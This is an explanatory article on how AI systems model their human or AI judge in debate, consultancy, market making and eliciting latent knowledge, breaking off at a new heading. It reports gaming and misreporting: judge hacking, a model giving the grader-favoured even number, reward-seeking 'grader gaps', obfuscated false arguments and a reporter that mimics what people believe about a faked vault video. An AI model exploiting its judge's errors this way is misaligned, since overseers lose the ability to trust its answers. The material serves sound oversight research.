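# How AI systems model the human judge in debate and AI-assisted oversight

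## What it means for an AI to model its judge

AI-assisted oversight is a family of methods for supervising an AI system on work that its human supervisor could not do or check alone. AI systems supply arguments, explanations or criticism to help the person decide. In debate, the best known of these methods, two AI systems argue against each other over the answer to a question and the person picks a winner. Researchers call such methods "scalable oversight".

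Debate and other forms of AI-assisted oversight end with a judge who decides which answer or argument to accept. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker language model standing in for a person (an AI judge). An AI that does well under these schemes must in some sense be able to predict what its judge knows, believes and will accept. That ability is its judge model. It could help the AI write honest explanations that the judge can follow, or it could help the AI win the judge over regardless of the truth. Researchers have worried about this second use since the schemes were first proposed.

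### Why people need help judging

People can supervise some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, by showing the AI what to do. Other tasks nobody can demonstrate, though anyone can recognise success. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. It also notes that supervision becomes harder when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. Somebody then has to point out the flaw, and the objection may have a flaw of its own. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

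People already struggle with oversight tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested 416 raters on 3,957 items of the sort an overseer meets, such as plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. Three raters voting together got 62.5% right, while Anthropic's Sonnet model alone got 65.3% right on the same items. The study kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so these figures are a poor guide to routine work. But the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, which is a decent reason to keep people involved and look for ways to help them.

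### How a verdict becomes a reward

A judge's mistakes matter more when an AI learns from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune language models, people score or rank a model's outputs. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues want one for debate too. It would judge most debates, and developers could check it by showing some of the same debates to people. The reward model is a separate network, whereas the judge model is an ability of the AI being trained.

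In this loop, truth affects training only through the judge's scores. If judges cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that do safety research, where tasks are so hard to supervise that human approval does not indicate correctness.

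An AI can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors because they are predictable. UK AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of these errors. Winning approval by exploiting them instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Random errors slow training by adding noise, but they give the AI no pattern to exploit.

### One question, four ways to judge it

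Michael and colleagues built a test that later researchers have copied. The judge must answer a question about a science-fiction story that the judge has not read. The stories run to about 28,000 characters, and because they are fiction, general knowledge hardly helps. Experts who have the full text try to persuade the judge and can reveal short verbatim quotations, which the software certifies as real. (Their experts were mostly people, many from New York University's debate team, standing in for future AI systems.)

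An invented question of this type is "Why does the pilot dump her cargo?" The choices are that she was short of fuel or that she had found out what was in the crates, and the second is true.

In a debate, one AI defends the fuel answer, the other defends the crates, and each is rewarded for winning. In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, each side writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, then they take turns until the judge ends the debate. Each turn allows 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation, so a round reveals under 2% of the story. Experimenters usually assign the sides, but in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, neither AI has to lie, and both may give the same answer if they think it is right.

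In consultancy, unlike debate, a single AI argues for one answer, and the judge can question it but hears from nobody else. In the usual experiment, the consultant is assigned the true answer half the time and the false one the other half. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the consultant is sometimes deliberately dishonest.

Because that assumption is harsh, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for. The consultant has no critic, but it does not have to defend an answer it would reject, which is why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy as the cleaner baseline for comparing with debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) puts its human participants in this position throughout.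 Open consultancy is also close to ordinary use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. The danger is that an AI that has misread the story and sincerely favours the fuel answer may persuade the judge of it.

In assisted evaluation, a looser setup than debate, a person rates an AI's output with help from an AI, such as a critique, evidence or a list of things to check. In the story about the pilot, for example, a second AI might point out that the fuel gauge shows a full tank two pages before she opens the airlock.

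Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but without Sonnet's confidence. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts, filled in those it was sure of and left the rest to the rater. The candidate answers hardly changed overall accuracy (61.7%, against 62.5% without help), but raters did 7.3 points better with help on questions Sonnet got right and worse on those it got wrong (20.6%, against 36.7% without help). The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the drop, but we would expect this pattern if the raters had picked up the model's errors along with its knowledge.

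### What the judge knows and what the judge will accept

An AI's model of its judge predicts two things. One is what the judge knows. Irving and colleagues imagine two AI systems debating where their judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which seems better because it is warmer, until the first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. This works because the judge had forgotten about the passport. An AI that can predict such gaps can decide which facts to bring up, which words to define and which steps to spell out in its explanation, much as a good teacher does.

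An AI can also predict what the judge will accept and tailor a sales pitch to it. As UK AISI notes, people who lack expertise often go by tone, confidence and crispness when they decide whether to trust an expert. They are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits what they already believe, which Irving and colleagues put first in their list of worries about debate. Suppose the judge has read many stories in which pilots jettison cargo to save fuel. A consultant that predicts the judge will expect this can defend the fuel answer with one atmospheric quotation about a long journey home, and the judge will accept it because it fits those stories.

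In practice, the two overlap more than this suggests. Suppose an AI predicts that the judge doesn't know the pilot opened a crate. An honest explainer will quote that passage first, while a consultant defending the fuel answer will use the same prediction to decide to leave it out. So evidence that an AI tracks what its listener knows does not show how the AI will use that information.

### Explicit judge models and learned habits

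An AI's model of its judge is sometimes visible in its written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a partly trained OpenAI model had to produce a random odd number. A stray-looking block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned in writing that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

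A model's written reasoning often shows no sign that it has adapted to its judge. Suppose judges approve long, confident answers slightly more often than short, hesitant ones. Training on their verdicts will push a model towards a habit of writing long, confident answers, even if its reasoning never mentions a judge. In a coding example from Højmark and colleagues, a model can learn always to mark difficult tests as ones to skip, without considering how its reward works. A model can also hold beliefs about its grader and act on them without stating them, so Højmark and colleagues consider written reasoning a poor measuring tool.

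One way to test whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader is to change those beliefs and watch its behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned two copies of one model on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy writes in that style minus how often the second does. A large positive gap means the model follows whatever it believes the grader likes, against the other authority's wishes.

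The gap trended upward across checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. As a check, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit its reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its judge prefers. But the graders were characters in documents, whose preference the model could recall from what it had learned, and a human judge's beliefs are harder to work out. The method would also miss a pure habit, since if a model skips difficult tests whatever the grader prefers, both copies will skip them.

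### Truth advantage

An AI that gets better at modelling its judge will presumably also get better at persuading that judge. The effect on oversight depends on whether its persuasiveness improves more when it argues for the truth or against it.

In an example with invented numbers, a consultant has a crude judge model, and the judge accepts its best argument for the true answer 60% of the time and its best argument for a false answer 55% of the time. With a finer judge model, the same consultant's rates rise to 80% and 85%. But the truth advantage, which is the acceptance rate for the true answer minus the rate for the false one, falls from +5 points to −5.

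The two percentages need not add up to 100 because they come from separate conversations, one in which the judge hears a case for the truth and one in which the judge hears a case for a falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make this point about their own measure, the agent score difference, which is the closest published relative of truth advantage:

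agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. With 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. With the invented percentages, the formula's value moves from about +0.09 to −0.06, changing sign as the truth advantage does. A debate between identical debaters who write simultaneously is a special case because the judge reads one transcript containing both sides' arguments, so the two probabilities must sum to one and each side can gain only at the other's expense.

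Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) estimate the same quantity in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They rate each debater separately for arguing the correct answer and for arguing the incorrect one, then take the difference between the two ratings. Kenton and colleagues do the same.

Judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right, can rise while the truth advantage turns negative. Suppose that in open consultancy the invented consultant picks the true answer on 90% of two-choice questions, so that a judge who rejects a false answer chooses the true one. With the crude judge model, the judge accepts 60% of true answers and rejects 45% of false ones, so accuracy is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5%. With the finer model, those rates are 80% and 15%, and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 15%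 = 73.5%, even though the judge is now worse at catching the consultant when it is wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side over 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems, this scheme would have high accuracy while providing no oversight.

The sign of the truth advantage matters because of training. An AI rewarded for acceptance gets more reward for telling the truth in the crude case and for arguing for falsehoods in the fine case. In the model that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use, an AI that always takes the side with the higher reward will switch to the false answer as soon as the truth advantage drops below zero, however slightly. Real training is noisier, so the size of the advantage matters too. Still, the thing to look for in any experiment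 is whether the truth advantage rises or falls as the AI gets better at predicting its judge.

On the hopeful view, human judgments become more accurate as AIs model the judge better. A better model helps an AI find an explanation that this particular judge can follow. In debate, an opponent can also expose a lie, which Irving and colleagues expect to be easier than lying successfully.

One worry is that judges become less accurate as AIs model them better. An AI that learns its judge's systematic errors can tailor a false answer to exploit them, but it can't change the content of a true answer to suit the judge without making it false. In the extreme case, the AI becomes a human simulator, which answers questions by predicting what a person would believe.

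## The theory that an opponent keeps persuasion honest

Debate is meant to work even when the AI systems know exactly what will fool their judge. Each debater may try to exploit the judge's errors, but its opponent knows the judge equally well and gains by exposing the attempt. Irving and colleagues proposed this defence in 2018, and later theorists have mostly asked what the opponent must be able to do for it to work.

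### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

In the proposed game, the judge picks the winner of a debate under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but nobody has an independent test of honesty to base the reward on, and the two could both be rewarded for agreeing on the same lie.

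Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a lie has to fit everything else that is true. To try this out, the team built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal a single pixel. In one example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it something else and says it is a blade of grass. But grass would show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so he has to find another explanation. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. The team found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally, and they say that the claim needs to be tested in each new setting.

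If the claim holds, the hope is that honesty will be the equilibrium, meaning neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone. Both debaters would then look for the most convincing way to tell the truth, and a better model of the judge would make them better at explaining it. But training might not stay at that equilibrium. Once both debaters are honest, they get no practice at catching lies and may forget how, so one of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

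### What a limited judge can decide

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In the holiday example, the first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can answer that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Each picks the objection it expects the other can't answer instead of listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali, and the debate ends when one of them runs out of answers.

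To see how far this could stretch, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that must finish in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI supplies an argument x and H only checks it, H can settle the questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. An opponent who can reply with any y adds a further condition:

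there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

Here q is the question. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

Their example is counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count between the two halves, so she claims four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second half, and she claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. He challenges 13 to 16, and she claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. When he challenges 15–16, she has to name a prime and says 15. H finds that 15 is divisible by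 3, and Alice loses. H has done a few additions and checked one number. For a range of a billion numbers, Bob would need about thirty challenges.

Knowing H well doesn't help Alice, because H makes no mistakes on the steps it checks and Bob can always find the half where she has hidden the error. To do this, Bob must know the true count for every range, which the proof allows by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. The proof also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a human judge already has systematic errors. Irving and colleagues call the complexity classes analogies only. They expect the best debaters to learn to influence the judge's belief bias, which would help if that bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

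### An experiment with a near-perfect judge model

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment with AI debaters, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen lit pixels. It got 59.4% right with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then stopped training it and gave two debaters the full image. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one. The debaters took turns revealing one lit pixel at a time, and the judge chose between the two digits.

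The honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. The scoring favored the liar, because the experimenters tried all nine possible false digits for each image and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. They averaged three games for each lie to make it less likely to succeed by luck. Without the averaging, the honest side won 87.7% and 83.8%.

The debaters could consult the judge directly, so they did not have to learn anything about it. They chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that turn out well. For each move they simulated 10,000 continuations, and the actual judge scored the end of each one. Both sides therefore had a near-perfect model of the judge and could test a deception before using it.

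The liar found the judge's weak spots, in a small case of judge hacking. When the judge saw randomly chosen pixels, its errors were scattered across the digits, but successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably an artefact of the rules, which let debaters reveal only lit pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't rebut a false 8 in the natural way, by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have ink.

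The honest side also won much less often when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. In this second version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, and the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

This is decent evidence that truth can keep an advantage when both debaters know their judge almost perfectly. But the 59.4% baseline comes from random pixels, and a lone honest adviser would also choose informative ones, so we can't credit the opponent with the whole gain. The setting also favors honesty, since the debaters could not show false pixels and were equally strong.

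### When the judge runs out of patience

Real judges also have limited time. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a toy model called feature debate to study what happens then. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one true fact per round for N rounds. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. Each debater wants the judge's final belief, b, to land closer to its own answer than to its opponent's. If their answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

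|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second debater gets the negative of that.

In an invented case, two debaters argue before a judge about whether a ship is fit to fly. It is fit only if the engine, the hull and the airlock have all passed inspection, and the judge initially gives each a 50% chance of having passed. All three passed. The honest debater puts the probability that the ship is fit at 100% and reveals one passed inspection each round. The liar puts it at 0% and talks about the colour of the seats.

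| Rounds | Judge's final belief that the ship is fit | Honest debater's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | +1 |

Three rounds are enough for the truth to win. Kovařík and Carey prove in general that N rounds are enough when the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If the answer depends on N + 1 facts, the error can be as large as possible.

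The ship case depends partly on the judge's naivety, since a more suspicious judge would notice that the liar never mentions a failed inspection. It also depends on the debaters being unable to make general claims. If the honest debater could say "all three passed", the liar would have to name the one that failed, and the debate would end in one exchange. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to making debate work.

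A debater can also win by confusing the judge. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its three switches are up. All three are up, so the lamp is on, but the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, and so initially gives a 3% chance that the lamp is on. If a debater reveals that one switch is up, the judge's estimate rises to 98%. Revealing a second lowers it to 1%. Whoever speaks last in a one-round debate therefore wins, even though every statement is true and the judge calculates the probabilities correctly.

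A losing debater can also stall by raising a plausible objection that takes longer to answer than to make. In the ship debate, the liar might reveal that an inspector grounded the ship last spring. If the honest debater needs three turns to explain the repair, the liar has used up those three turns with one of its own, and may keep doing this until the judge runs out of patience.

These failures suggest checking whether the result changes when the speaking order is swapped. In the lamp debate, the judge ends at 3% or 98% depending on who speaks last, and Kovařík and Carey show that the possible error is at least half of that gap. But this check can miss failures. In the one-round ship debate, the order makes no difference, yet the judge gives a perfectly good ship only a 25% chance of being fit.

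Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Each fact then shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount, and both debaters do best by revealing their strongest facts. Any remaining error comes from the difference between the two sides' unrevealed evidence. If the debaters lead with their best points, the judge can stop as soon as the one who is behind can no longer catch up.

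### Training an AI to predict the judge's final belief

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes deliberately training an AI system to model the judge. This system, the predictor, estimates the judge's final belief about a question. A second system, the adversary, looks for an argument that will move that estimate as far as possible in either direction. They repeat this until the estimate stops moving, and the judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final belief. Training rewards the adversary for the movement it causes and penalises the predictor for missing the judge's final belief. After training, developers discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

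One round on the question about the pilot might go as follows, with invented numbers. The predictor first estimates that the judge will end up 30% confident that she dumped her cargo because of what was in the crates. The adversary quotes the passage about the full fuel gauge, which raises the estimate to 75% and earns the adversary 45 points. It then quotes a mechanic who says that the gauge sticks, which lowers the estimate to 60% and earns 15 more. When it quotes the pilot testing the gauge, the estimate returns to 75%. No other argument changes the estimate, and the judge reads all three passages and reports 75%. The predictor's first estimate was 45 points too low. Over many questions, it should learn to start near the final figure, leaving the adversary little to earn.

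The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a trader can buy shares that pay out if a claim turns out true, and can also change how likely the claim is. The trader profits most by moving the probability as far as possible from the current price. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody can find a way to move it further. In Hubinger's scheme, the price is the predictor's estimate, and arguing is the only way to move it.

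At equilibrium, the predictor's answer is what the judge would believe after hearing every argument the adversary could find. This covers more than a debate between two answers, since the adversary may argue for any answer. But the answer can still be false, as Hubinger acknowledges. If the judge finds a false argument more convincing than every rebuttal, the predictor will correctly predict the false belief and report it. The trained predictor is a human simulator, although it simulates a person who has heard far more arguments than most people do. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which adapts the idea to language models, presents market making as an alternative to a contest of persuasion. In Hubinger's version, though, the answer still depends on what the judge finds persuasive.

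Training may not reach the equilibrium either. A judge like the one in the lamp example would keep changing their mind with each new fact. The adversary also has to be myopic, optimizing only for the effect of its current argument. An adversary that planned ahead would release its evidence in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger wants developers to check for myopia during training, and expects this to be easier than the equivalent check in debate. Debaters may plan within a single debate but not beyond it, and that boundary is hard to verify.

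A judge in market making also has to read more. In the prime-counting debate, the judge could follow one path of challenges instead of checking the whole calculation. In market making, no opponent directs the judge's attention to the one step that matters, so the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments themselves.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half contained the lie, but a debater can't always find the error in an opponent's argument. For *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a new trick. To stop debaters from shifting the meaning of their words, for example, they let each side cross-examine a stand-in for the other who knew the debate only up to an earlier point. Even after all their fixes,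 a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They give a recipe for building such an argument. Say a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks some other claim, A, which is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

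Because F is false, exactly one of these two statements is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is false. Nobody in the debate knows whether A is true, so the opponent doesn't know which statement to attack. The debater can then defend each statement the same way, using a new uncertain claim each time, which gives four statements, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false. An opponent who challenges a statement at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

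This debater needs only a very simple model of the judge. It has to know that neither the judge nor the opponent can find its error, even if it doesn't know where the error is or what biases the judge has.

The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long, and a single mistake could invalidate them. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number is not prime and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody knows. The dishonest debater can also say that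 the honest proof must have a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks individual steps, every step in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

They don't expect this example to cause trouble, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is famously hard and checking a proof is not. They worry more about ordinary subjects. They built obfuscated arguments about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and as far as they could tell, they could do the same for every physics question they studied. They don't report how often these arguments fooled judges, and they were less sure that obfuscation helped in free-form debates, where a liar has easier tricks. So the evidence shows that people can build such arguments, but not how often trained AI systems would.

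If the problem is common, debate can do much less than the theory suggested. The PSPACE result depends on debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also identify this assumption as a limit of the original framework in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. With ordinary debaters, Barnes and Christiano conclude, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. The corresponding class is MA, in which a checker with access to random numbers verifies a complete written proof. Experts know a great deal that doesn't fit this description. A physicist with long experience of similar problems may be right to be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

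### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Someone faced with an obfuscated argument can still estimate how likely each step is to be wrong. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that uses such estimates, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the proofs. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one where it thinks the estimate is wrong, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide.

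Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. In the older version of debate, the estimator would have to point to the false claim and would usually miss. Here, it can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. To earn a reward, the prover has to say which estimate is off and in which direction, but it can only guess because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The proofs show that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the truth, using a manageable amount of computing power. A dishonest prover's expected reward is then close to zero.

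An honest prover wins by tracing the estimator's errors to smaller and smaller claims. If the estimator gives a true claim too low a probability, it must also undervalue one of the smaller claims that support it. The prover picks that one and repeats the process until the judge decides the last claim. The rewards grow with each round, so winning the last one outweighs all the prover's earlier losses.

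That only works if the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not add up to a large error about the main one. An argument that needs every step to be right is not stable. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 necessary steps a 99.9% chance of being true and treats them as independent, it can give the whole argument only a 37% chance. But if a claim has five independent pieces of evidence and needs only three of them to hold up, a 90% chance for each piece gives the claim a 99% chance. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open how many real questions have it. Judges would also have to recognise independence, and five witnesses may seem independent even though they all heard the story from the same person.

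Without stability, the protocol still discourages lying, but an honest prover may be unable to win. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of scheme. She had always thought the difficulty was how to trust honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

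The protocol also assumes that the prover and the estimator have similar abilities. A much stronger prover might know where the flaw is and keep the estimator from seeing it. Every debate also still ends with a person judging the smallest claims. If that person's errors are predictable, a prover can steer the debate towards them, even if the estimator assigns its probabilities carefully.

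## The theory that predicting the judge can replace telling the truth

An AI that can answer each question with whatever the judge would believe doesn't need to win an argument. Several groups have tried to work out when training would produce such an AI and what an overseer could do about it.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault. It protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the cameras will show if the AI follows it. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video this model rates highest.

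A bad plan might look good on video because it replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. The predictor has to represent this tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the video correctly, but the people watching see only a diamond on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information like this, which the predictor has and the viewers lack, and they want a training method that makes an AI report it.

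The first attempt adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so developers would train the reporter on easy ones and hope that it also answers the hard ones honestly.

Two different reporters would do well on the easy cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position, checks whether it is on the pedestal, and answers. The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that belief as its answer.

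| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training questions all resemble the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score, but the owner cares about the third row.

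### Ten wrong labels in a thousand

The simulator and the translator fit the training data equally well when every label is correct, but the simulator can fit better when some labels are wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get ten wrong because an empty pedestal looks occupied in a certain light. The simulator predicts these mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator answers every question correctly and matches only 990. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator.

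If the ten mistakes were random slips of the finger, the simulator couldn't predict them either, and both reporters would match about 990.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to cope with bad labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. An AI that can predict both the truth and the person's answer should be able to do this well, so here a good model of the judge would help honesty. Developers could also search for the few labels that do most to push training towards the simulator, then recheck or discard them.

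The acceptable rate of label errors depends on how much data training requires. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will do. If it takes a billion, they may all have to be free of confident mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think careful labelling might achieve even this, so they mostly set label errors aside and ask which reporter training would produce if the labels were perfect.

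### Penalties for simulating people

Researchers study this possibility with a game in which one proposes a training method and another describes a possible world where it fails. A single plausible failure is enough to reject the method, so the counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it would usually fail.

The first proposals improve the training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video with what she really did. A reporter that simulates a casual observer would get questions about these videos wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks every trick a person could think of would get them right. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

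AI assistants could teach people more, perhaps through debate. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if such methods work as intended, a predictor could rely on facts that no assistant or debater trained with the same compute could explain to a judge. Training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training an AI that can explain it. For example, a future system might predict how proteins fold, while a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train.

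Other proposals keep the data and add a penalty that should be larger for the simulator. One penalises complexity, since the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the translator needs long rules for deciding which arrangements of atoms count as a person in the room, while the simulator stays the same size.

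Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation. The simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if imitating human reasoning about the training questions takes too little computation, although a clever choice of questions might prevent that.

Another penalty discourages late answers, because the simulator needs the finished video, whereas the translator could answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs. The penalty can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is certain that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter rewarded for answering early could learn to say "safe" whenever it finds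 that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so.

Developers could also compare the reporter's answers across similar cases, because a simulator would report tampering only when people can see it. But a more elaborate simulator could predict which answers would look consistent to the people comparing them. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether this would take more work than honest translation.

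In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One proposal would penalise a reporter if its internal workings help another model predict human behaviour, which is in effect a search for a hidden model of the judge. The counterexample is a simulator whose workings are too scrambled to be useful for anything else, but which may still be simpler and faster than a translator.

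Another entry uses the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, twice as fast on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing unusual. A translator would give almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but a simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise sudden changes in the answer when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But a small change in that state can represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning.

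None of the prize-winning ideas solved the problem in every imaginable case. Christiano had put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### A reporter that means well

A reporter can fail as a "human simulator" without trying to please people, despite what the name suggests. Suppose it learns to answer the easy questions by reasoning about the video much as a person would. Its goal, if it has one, may be to answer correctly. It will still call the diamond safe when the video is a good fake, because it has never learned to read the predictor and the video is its only evidence.

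On this reading, the problem is poor generalisation. If a reporter is trained only on questions people can answer, nothing in its training pushes it to become able to answer harder ones. The predictor can learn more because it trains on camera footage, which people don't have to label. The reporter benefits from that only if it learns to use the predictor's calculations. Giving the reporter better goals would not help, and neither would finding one that reasons in some non-human way from the video alone.

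The two readings become more similar when the labels contain errors. A reporter that only tries to work out the answer will disagree with the labellers' mistakes, and training will penalise it for disagreeing. The more the labels reflect the labellers' biases, the more training favours predicting what people think.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

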